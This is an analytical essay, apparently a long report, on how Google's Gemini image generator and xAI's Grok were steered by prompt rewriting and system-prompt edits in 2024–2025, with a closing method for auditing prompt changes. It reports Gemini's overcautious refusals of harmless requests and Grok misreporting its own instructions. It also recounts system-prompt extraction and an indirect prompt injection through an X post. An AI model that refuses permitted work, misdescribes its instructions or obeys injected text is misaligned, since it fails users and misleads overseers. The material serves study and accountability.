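In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard. Users typed a description, and a separate model called Imagen 2 drew the picture. Three weeks later, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because it was drawing historical figures with the wrong race or sex and often refusing to draw white people.

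### From launch to relaunch

The Gemini images that spread on social media included Black American Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Requests for images of white people often failed, and conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias.

Google first responded on 21 February, when its communications team wrote on X that showing a wide range of people was generally good because people around the world use Gemini, but that the image generator was "missing the mark here". Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reports that the company paused images of people the next morning.

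On Friday Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published Google's fullest explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

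In a memo to staff the following Tuesday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded that Gemini's responses had "shown bias". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines and better testing before launches, but didn't say what had caused the problem. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reproduces the memo in full. At an event in San Francisco, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the pictures mostly on a lack of thorough testing, and said Gemini should already be at least 80 percent better on the test cases Google had covered, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI* (2024).

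Gemini couldn't generate images of people for six months. Google's *New in Gemini* announced the feature's return in August 2024, at first in English and only for paying customers. The images now came from a newer model, Imagen 3. Google also cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output. It still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. Google didn't say what the technical improvements were or whether it still adjusted users' requests to make the results more diverse. Free users still didn't have the feature in October, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024), but got it later.

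### How a request becomes a different request

Image generators produce better pictures from long descriptions than from short ones, so developers often have a language model expand what the user typed. Developers can use the same step to add words about who should appear. Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, published in March 2024 and based on accounts from unnamed employees, gives the most detailed description of how Google did this, using the example of a request for a picture of a car mechanic.

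1. The user types "show me an auto mechanic". Gemini recognizes a request for a picture and passes it to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite such requests.
2. The smaller model turns it into several longer requests. One specifies an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, another an African American woman holding a wrench, and another a Native American in a hard hat.
3. The image model checks these requests against Google's safety rules, draws the pictures and checks them again.
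4. The user, who mentioned neither race nor sex, receives pictures of those people.

If a user types "show me a German soldier in 1943" and the rewriter adds a race to the prompt, as it would for a mechanic, the image model might receive a request for a Black German soldier and draw one as instructed. The mistake is in the rewriting, which lacked an exception for requests where the historical setting determines what people looked like.

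According to Solana, Google had a third language model produce example rewrites from a diversity "preamble" several pages long, then trained the rewriter, a smaller model, on those examples. It used LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. If this is right, editing the preamble would have changed nothing until someone generated new examples and retrained the rewriter. The rewriting still counts as a system-level instruction (S), because the image model's weights stayed the same. But it would have been harder to correct than a sentence in a system prompt, which may help explain why Google switched the feature off instead of quickly patching it.

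### DALL-E 2 and the skew behind the fix

OpenAI had announced a similar change to its image generator, DALL-E 2, on 18 July 2022 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. When a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving race or gender, OpenAI would apply a new technique "at the system level" so that the pictures better reflected the world's population. It didn't say what the technique was.

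Users soon discovered that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts, because some of those words appeared in the pictures. One researcher got a picture of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK", a word that was not in the request. OpenAI then confirmed the practice. A spokesperson told New Scientist, for *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. In *A Sign That Spells*, Offert and Phan (2022) objected that OpenAI had put words in users' mouths and had fixed "the user" instead of the model. A poster on OpenAI's own forum complained, in *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, that people who choose their wording carefully to get a particular picture lose control of it when someone else adds to the prompt.

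OpenAI was responding to skewed results. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reports that early users who asked DALL-E for a "builder" got only men and those who asked for a "flight attendant" got only women. After the change, users in OpenAI's internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that compares two percentages, the earlier one was at most about 8%, since the later one can't exceed 100%.

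OpenAI caused some of the skew itself. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the company's filtered images sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the unfiltered set. OpenAI corrected for this during training, so rewriting prompts was not the only remedy, though it was probably the quickest for a model that had already finished training.

Two years later, Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested the successor, DALL-E 3, and could see the rewritten prompts as well as the pictures. When they asked for "a group of rich people", a typical rewritten prompt began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people" and went on to describe a mansion. Slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a mix of skin tones. When they asked only for "rich people", the rewriter added nothing about diversity and the pictures showed little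 of it.

They also asked 20 times for "a successful person". The rewritten prompts mentioned tailored suits and city offices but not race, sex or age, and all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. If the image model had drawn white men even half the time, the chance of getting 20 in a row would be about one in a million. The skew came from the image model, and the rewriting system that was supposed to counter it did not remove it. The results also suggest why Google might have used blunter terms. The word "diverse" changed fewer than half of the pictures, whereas a phrase like "an Asian auto mechanic" states the person's race explicitly.

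### How good the evidence is

Raghavan's post establishes that Google deliberately adjusted Gemini to show a range of people and that this adjustment caused the historically inaccurate pictures. A company has little reason to invent such an admission. But Raghavan never mentioned rewriting users' prompts. He wrote about "tuning", which could mean training the image model, training another model or editing instructions.

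Platformer stated as fact that Gemini rewrote prompts, without attributing the claim to anyone at Google. Its author had seen ChatGPT add racial and gender terms to his own DALL-E 3 prompts, so the inference was reasonable. The same issue advertised a podcast interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on "why Gemini rewrites your prompts". This makes it more likely that Google accepted the description, though an advertisement isn't a statement by Hassabis. Users also circulated instructions that Gemini appeared to reveal, but this is weaker evidence because a chatbot can make up plausible instructions.

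Solana's account has the most detail and is the hardest to check. The employees he cites are anonymous, and his outlet, Pirate Wires, was openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. But his account fits Google's wording well. If Google trained a small model to rewrite requests, "tuning" and "rewriting" describe the same thing. Albergotti also placed the fault in fine-tuning and in "software guardrails" on top of the underlying models.

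The adjustment is certain, and rewriting is very likely. The three-model arrangement is plausible, but its only source is one article. In none of these accounts did annotators influence the pictures, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a developer intervention.

The cause of the refusals is less clear. Platformer attributed them to prompt rewriting too, but a rewriter that adds an ethnicity should produce a picture of the wrong person, not a refusal. Raghavan treated them as a separate fault that developed "over time". The cause could have been training, perhaps with annotators who marked down answers about race, or a safety filter that Google had set too strictly, but Google has not said which.

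### Gemini's text answers

While the pictures were in the news, users also posted Gemini's written answers. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say definitively. It gave a similar non-answer when someone compared Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. Raghavan's post didn't address the text answers, and Pichai's memo only called them unacceptable, along with the images.

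Brin said Google was not sure why its model "leans left in many cases" and that this wasn't intentional. He added that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply would also find answers that feel far left. If he is right about the other companies, a shared cause is a better explanation than a rule specific to Google. The training text is an obvious candidate, given the left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues found. But companies can also have similar guidelines and hire similar annotators, so either of these could also explain a shared lean.

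Brin's uncertainty doesn't rule out Google's own rules as the cause, since a developer can cause a lean it did not intend. The Stalin answer doesn't look especially left-wing. It reads like the result of a rule against taking sides, applied to a question that has a defensible answer. If that guess is right, the Stalin answer and the images of German soldiers both came from a sensible default that lacked a necessary exception.

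When NPR's reporter tried the Stalin question within about a week, Gemini now replied that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths. This quick change suggests that Google edited an instruction or a filter, although a single reply could also differ by chance.

### Whether a picture can be an opinion

One view is that Gemini's images were mistakes about history, like others that chatbots make, and not expressed opinions. A picture of a Black German soldier is not a claim. A user who asked for a pope and got a picture of a woman could not infer Google's position on the ordination of women from it, and nobody at Google defended the picture as accurate. Platformer called the soldiers a factual error, which seems right.

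The argument is much weaker for requests with no historically correct answer. A generator asked for "a CEO" has to choose a sex and a skin colour, and no single choice is neutral. Over thousands of pictures, the choices convey an impression of who runs companies. OpenAI used the world's population as its standard, but the actual make-up of chief executives or the population of the user's country would each have given a different mix. Baum and Villasenor point out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo would differ in the people they show. Choosing among these standards is a political decision, even if the developer thinks of it as a technical one.

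Offert and Phan argue that leaving the model alone is also political. In their view, an image model that draws mostly white people accurately reproduces the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture, so its output isn't a statistical error. They also criticize OpenAI's remedy, which they say hides racial injustice and lets business continue as usual. If their premise is right, a developer who doesn't intervene still expresses a view, though that view comes from the training data.

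It therefore makes sense to treat the mix of people across many generic pictures as an expressed opinion, and a wrongly drawn historical figure as an error that may reveal an opinion. Selective refusals are easier to judge. If a generator draws a Black family on request but refuses to draw a white one, it has treated the two groups differently, regardless of how its pictures are interpreted. Anthropic's paired-prompt method would detect this without requiring anyone to decide what mix is right.

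### Ideology or a badly tested fix

Many of Google's critics thought its staff had imposed their politics on the product. *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) quoted former employees who blamed a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion above excellence. Solana's sources said colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team knew the system made even ordinary results worse. One source estimated that the system took up half of their engineering hours.

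The other reading is that Google tried to correct a real skew and did it badly. Albergotti thought that nobody at Google had set out to draw a female pope and that the AI race had forced the company to develop products faster. Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that the people responsible probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), summarizing a WIRED investigation, reports that employees who tested the generator without its safeguards found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. The employees asked for more time and urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether.

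Both sets of leaks fit poorly with Brin's explanation. If they are accurate, people at Google found the problems, first in the bare model and then in the corrected one, and the company launched anyway. Managers' handling of the test results would then be more to blame than the testing itself.

The two readings are compatible up to a point. A team that worries mainly about too little diversity will test for that and may not think to ask for a medieval king. Staff politics could explain why Google looked much harder for one error than the other, even if no one wanted the resulting pictures. But Google's culture can't be the whole explanation. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, and OpenAI had been adding terms to prompts since 2022.

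The best evidence for something more one-sided is how rarely white people seem to have appeared. If a rewriter followed OpenAI's rule and picked people by world population, about one in six would be white and one in twelve a white man. A set of four pictures would then contain no white man 71 percent of the time, since (11/12)⁴ ≈ 0.71, so one such set is weak evidence. Ten in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time. Users reported that nearly every attempt failed, and Block and Reingold say that a request for Nazis produced almost exclusively Black ones. These reports may exaggerate, because people tend to post their most striking results. If they don't, Google's system was doing more than matching the world's population.

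The preamble that Solana describes could largely settle which reading is correct, but Google didn't include it in its public explanation. A preamble that listed ethnicities and left out white people would support the first reading, while one that asked for a range of people without accounting for historical context would support the second.

### Questions from Congress

Republicans in Congress took up the episode quickly. The Office of Senator Lummis published a letter asking Google to explain the decisions behind the "diverse" Founding Fathers and to put factual accuracy above "ideological viewpoints" in training. The letter asked for separate answers about the image model and the text model, which was sensible because Google's executives had explained the two very differently. The 2025 US order on "woke AI" also refers to the pictures.

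The House Judiciary Committee investigated a different possible cause, whether government officials had coerced AI companies or colluded with them to censor speech. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to Google's parent company Alphabet and 15 other technology companies. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* reports that he wanted all their documents and communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. Such records might show whether anyone in government had asked Google for more diverse pictures, but they would be much less likely to include the rewriter's instructions or the results of Google's tests before launch.

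Jordan released a letter from Alphabet's lawyer that September. According to Caldwell (2025), Alphabet said that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company over users' posts about Covid-19. That is evidence of political pressure on Alphabet's platforms, but it doesn't explain why Gemini drew a Black soldier in a German uniform.

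## Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

Outsiders could often read xAI's instructions for Grok and compare its answers before and after an edit, whereas they had to infer Google's instructions for Gemini from the pictures it made.

People use Grok as a chat assistant or by tagging @grok under a post on X, the social network that xAI owns. The tagged version replies in public, often in fewer than 450 characters (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Because these replies are public, users notice changes quickly and can show each other what Grok wrote. xAI writes prompts for both versions, and changing one version's prompt may not change the other's.

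### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and within days it had embarrassed its owner. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it named Donald Trump and, in some screenshots, Musk. xAI quickly added an instruction that kept Grok from commenting on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). The team promised a permanent fix once it knew the cause.

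Grok 3 named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that an X user who posts as "Wyatt Walls" then published screenshots of Grok's system prompt, which included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

The line restricted which search results Grok could use but didn't change what Grok had learned in training. Walls soon got Grok to write a profane message accusing both men of posting wild claims.

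xAI confirmed the line on 23 February and withdrew it. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder who led its engineering, wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. Grok 3 was then six days old, so the line had been in its prompt for less than a week. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, asked Grok about Musk for an article the next day and got the reply "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation".

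Babuschkin said the episode showed the value of open prompts, since users had found the line and xAI had removed it. But The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display the prompt. Babuschkin replied that this instruction was only meant to stop Grok from accidentally pasting the prompt into answers.

By 13 April Grok's answer had changed again, and both Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied that it was hard to say who spread the most misinformation on X, even when The Decoder rephrased the question. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the cause was further training or an adjustment to the probabilities of Grok's outputs. When someone called for openness about such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

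Search results are another possible cause, because by April they would have included weeks of coverage of the dispute. Two models with different weights had changed their answers in the same way, and a cause outside the weights would explain this at least as well as separate retraining of both models.

### May: "white genocide" in South Africa

On 14 May, @grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that there is a plot to kill white people there, especially farmers, which a South African court called "imagined" in 2025. Users had asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, a picture of a dog and HBO's name changes. In the HBO reply, Grok gave the number of changes, then abruptly switched to farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". CNBC got such replies using several accounts, so faked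 screenshots can't be the whole explanation.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the @grok prompt that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't release the wording or name the employee. The only version of the wording comes from Grok itself. As quoted in *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, Grok replied that its prompt told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated".

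Platformer warned against trusting this account, and Grok's replies support only part of it. Grok raised the subject where it was irrelevant, but it didn't treat the claim as real. In the HBO reply, Grok said that courts and experts attributed the attacks to ordinary crime, and it ended by expressing scepticism about "both narratives". Either the model followed half of the instruction or it misreported it. Grok also had access to posts on X, where users were already guessing the cause, so it may have repeated their theory.

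xAI restored the previous prompt. By Thursday 15 May, when Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, asked about the subject, Grok called white genocide a "highly controversial and widely debunked claim". The instruction therefore lasted little more than a day at most.

Grok's remarks about the Holocaust are harder to explain. In mid-May it wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million murdered Jews because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder suggested that the unauthorized edit might also have caused this reply if, as Grok reported, the edit included an instruction to doubt mainstream narratives. But The Decoder dates the reply to 15 May, after the South Africa replies had stopped.

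The authorized prompt could also have caused Grok's answers on the Holocaust. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that an update around May added a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. If that warning was already in place when Grok gave those answers, Grok may have applied it to a subject its author did not have in mind. By 21 May, Grok's answers on the Holocaust relied on mainstream academic sources again.

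xAI said the person who made the South Africa edit had got around its code review. It promised checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files. Until then, readers had to coax the prompt out of Grok and trust the copy. GitHub keeps a dated history of each file, so anyone can compare two versions line by line, but the history contains only what xAI uploads.

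### July: the published line and the "deprecated" instructions

In June, an X user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Several studies supported the answer, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

xAI then added two instructions to the published prompt, on 6 or 7 July (accounts differ by a day). Grok was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It was also to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. One user reported Grok's view that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", for which it cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

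On Tuesday 8 July, Grok's posts became openly antisemitic. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children killed by a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, and Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

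#### xAI's explanation

xAI apologized late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement at length. An update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July had brought back "deprecated" instructions, a programmer's term for something retired but not yet deleted. xAI said it had run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stops, and had found three passages responsible:

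- Grok should "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

xAI said Grok had followed these lines at the expense of its core values and echoed whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. The company said the update had been live for 16 hours and that it had since removed the old code.

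#### What outsiders could verify

Anyone could read the antisemitic posts in screenshots and the "politically incorrect" line on GitHub. The timing also fits xAI's account. Sixteen hours after 11 PM Pacific is 3 PM, or 6 PM on the East Coast, about when the @grok account described its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error". The published line had been live for at least part of a day before the update, and the complaints then were about conservative answers, not praise of Hitler.

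But only xAI could confirm that the deprecated instructions had been running. Willison (2025), in *10 posts tagged “xai”*, found that the text xAI blamed, about offending people, was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI had promised to publish its prompts less than two months before it blamed its worst episode on this text. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged it to automate the process.

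Willison also cites the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who found in 2024 that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Even a complete repository would omit these details, which differ between users.

Willison had at first suspected the two published lines. xAI's explanation doesn't rule them out, because one of them encouraged politically incorrect claims and the old line similarly encouraged offending people who objected to such claims. xAI also removed that published line from Grok 3 after the posts. It may have thought the line had contributed, or it may have been removing anything suspicious in an emergency before it knew the cause.

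An outsider with access to Grok 3 could have given it the Steinberg thread with each set of lines separately, then with both together. As Timoneda notes, Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody outside xAI can now run that test.

The programmer Ian Bicking, in a comment that Willison quotes, objected to blaming any prompt. He argued that a small prompt change cannot push other models into Nazism, and that Grok's reaction to such a change pointed to looser safety work at xAI. This seems right, and it doesn't contradict the company's account. An instruction's effect depends on the model's weights as well as the wording, and the same three lines might have made a different chatbot merely rude. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories.

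#### The line returns

xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" line only briefly. Grok 4, which it launched on 9 July, came with the same permission in its prompt, as Willison noticed with surprise. After the apology xAI kept it but tightened the condition, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok now needed "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", and had to assume that X users were biased as well as the media. The company also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular format or a partisan response to a subjective political question.

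### The New York Times test

The New York Times tested how Grok's political answers changed between May and July 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They recreated older versions of the chatbot by supplying system prompts that xAI had used at different dates.

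When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt, but replied under the 6 July prompt that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports this leftward shift, while The Decoder says only that Grok still leaned left on social topics.

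The number of answers that moved right is, by itself, fairly weak evidence of a general push to the right. For example, if 35 answers were each equally likely to move left or right, at least 21 would move right about 16 percent of the time. A larger majority would be more convincing. The way the answers divided by subject is also stronger evidence than the count.

The reversals are better evidence that the prompts mattered, because a steady drift in the model, or in public opinion on X, would not produce a swing in each direction within a week. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 8 July, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". On 11 July, after xAI had told it not to "blindly trust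 secondary sources like the mainstream media", it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers.

The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison comes close to measuring the instruction effect, with an empty prompt as the baseline, and suggests that much of the public version's lean came from xAI's instructions.

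The test isolates the prompt's effect only if the Times used the same weights throughout, and xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in the middle of the period. Questions sent through the API also lack a thread of X posts, which mattered a great deal on 8 July. Chance variation between runs is less of a concern because the newspaper examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025), or roughly 50 or more per question across all versions.

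The leftward movement on social questions may come from how general the instructions were. xAI told Grok to distrust the media and to state unpopular claims that it could substantiate, but didn't specify which claims those were, so Grok relied on its training to identify them. If the training text supported liberal conclusions on discrimination, an instruction to speak more bluntly could make Grok state them more firmly. To move those answers right, xAI would probably have had to specify positions or retrain the model.

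### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, although no published instruction called for this. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on other controversial subjects, including immigration. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that a question about colonizing Mars also triggered it. Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

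Willison (2025) asked Grok "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and told it to answer in one word. Grok's visible reasoning showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance and then searched his posts on X. It answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". These are single runs, so the difference could be due to chance, but what Grok looked up may well have decided its answer.

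#### Willison's hypothesis and xAI's account

Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither of the texts it supplied mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt instructed Grok to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders". Willison's best guess was that Grok often looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

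When Willison asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. This supports the explanation that Grok took "you" in the original question to include its owner, since Musk's views would be much less relevant to the reworded question.

Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) was more suspicious and called the searches a "smoking gun". A hidden instruction could have caused them, especially since xAI admitted that same week that unpublished instructions had been running on X. But xAI's next step makes this less likely. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that by 13 July xAI had added a comment to the prompt saying that relying on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking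 AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". If a hidden instruction had caused the searches, xAI could have deleted it instead of changing the model.

On 15 July, xAI gave the same explanation as Willison. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that as xAI's product it should look for what the company or Musk had said and align with that. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt that Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

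Willison (2025) also reports that Grok 4, which had no surname, searched the web when users asked for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme. In response, xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. The company later added the words "even when asked". Without these edits, what other people had written about Grok's worst posts could have kept influencing its answers.

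The searches don't fit the definition of a developer intervention, because xAI apparently wrote no instruction requesting them. They came from the weights and influenced the answers through the retrieved pages. The Grok 4 prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, does open with an ordinary instruction that may have contributed, "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". An experimenter could test Willison's hypothesis by removing that sentence or naming another company in it, then counting the searches for Musk. Even if the effect was unintended, users who asked for Grok's opinion could get an answer based on its owner's opinion.

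### Answers that changed after July 2025

Later changes in Grok's answers are harder to tie to particular wording. Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 took positions on abortion more readily in July 2026 than Grok 3 had that February, but could not tell whether xAI had intended the change.

Users can also affect Grok's answers without xAI editing anything. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer showed that a post on X containing hidden instructions and an unusual keyword could make Grok write a haiku advertising an AI product whenever someone used that keyword. Grok found the post through search and followed the instructions in it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

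In August 2026, Grok blamed prompt injection for its false accusations against Musk and its call for assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, as the May episode showed, but such an attack is plausible on X, where strangers write much of Grok's input. A strange political reply there therefore doesn't by itself show that xAI changed anything.

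### Accident, employee or company policy

xAI's explanations suggest a defence against the charge that the company put its politics into Grok. Individual employees made the February and May edits without permission, an update caused the July posts by mistake, and the searches for Musk's views were a side effect. xAI corrected each problem within days. The results also hurt the company, which had no reason to want its product to praise Hitler or bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball.

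This defence is fairly good for February and May. xAI disowned both edits, and the South Africa instruction was so clumsy that a careful company would probably not have approved it. Paul Graham, cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, thought the replies looked like "buggy behavior" from a recent patch. Still, the first edit protected Musk from criticism, and the second raised a subject he had often posted about. xAI never named the people responsible, so outsiders can't check whether they acted alone. Those people may also have guessed what Musk would like without being told. In May, even after the February edit, one person could still get around xAI's review process.

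The defence is weaker for the deprecated lines. Their return may have been an accident, but someone at xAI must have written them and put them into use earlier. The company had told Grok not to be afraid to offend politically correct people, even if it no longer meant that instruction to apply in July.

The published edits to Grok's system prompt matched aims Musk had stated openly. He presented Grok as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots and wrote in July that he was "working on fixing" its wokeness. In June he had asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Many of the replies were false, including claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised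 to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer to the same question then became "low fertility rates", a concern Musk promotes.

Musk would describe his aim as accuracy, and xAI says it wants political neutrality. A one-sided instruction could correct a bias that Grok had learned in training, as could the guidelines that told xAI's annotators to look for "woke ideology". The Decoder reported that researchers had found Grok 2 further left than ChatGPT, although Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Grok had always been further right than other chatbots. But the Times found that Grok without the public instructions was already about as neutral as ChatGPT and Gemini. Someone who considers all three biased could still call the edits a correction, but a developer who did so would be making a political judgement.

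Grok is still not a reliable voice for Musk. Platformer notes that it often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues, and the Times found that a third of its answers moved in a direction he would not have wanted. The published instructions are evidence of what xAI wanted, even where the model did something else. The company apologized for the antisemitic posts and removed the old lines it blamed. But it kept the "politically incorrect" line in Grok 4, and on 15 July, a week after the posts, it restored the line to the public version on X. Because xAI published, withdrew and then restored this instruction, an accident or a rogue employee can't explain it.

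## Experiments that change only the instructions

When xAI edited Grok's prompt in July 2025, it was also replacing Grok 3 with Grok 4, and the posts that Grok could read on X kept changing. Any of these could have altered Grok's answers. An experimenter can rule out the other explanations by asking the same model the same questions twice and changing only the instructions. Both runs then share the same weights W, and the same training data and annotators' judgements behind them. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the instructions caused the difference.

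Annotators can still affect the size of the difference, since a model whose annotators rewarded refusals may not follow an instruction that another model would.

### Detecting a changed prompt from the answers

In *Don't Change My View*, Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett ask whether an outsider could tell from a chatbot's answers alone that its developer had begun to steer it. They adapt Prompt Detective, a statistical test that Levin and colleagues designed to show whether someone had copied a company's secret system prompt.

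1. The auditor asks the chatbot several questions on a sensitive topic, each of them k times, and repeats this at a later date.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The auditor averages the embeddings from each date, which gives two vectors, μ₁ and μ₂, and computes their cosine similarity, s = μ₁·μ₂ / (|μ₁||μ₂|). This equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
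4. For each question, the auditor pools the 2k answers, splits them at random into two new batches, and computes s again. Many repetitions show how much s varies by chance.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits whose similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If 12 splits in 1,000 are, p = 0.012. Below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the prompt has changed.

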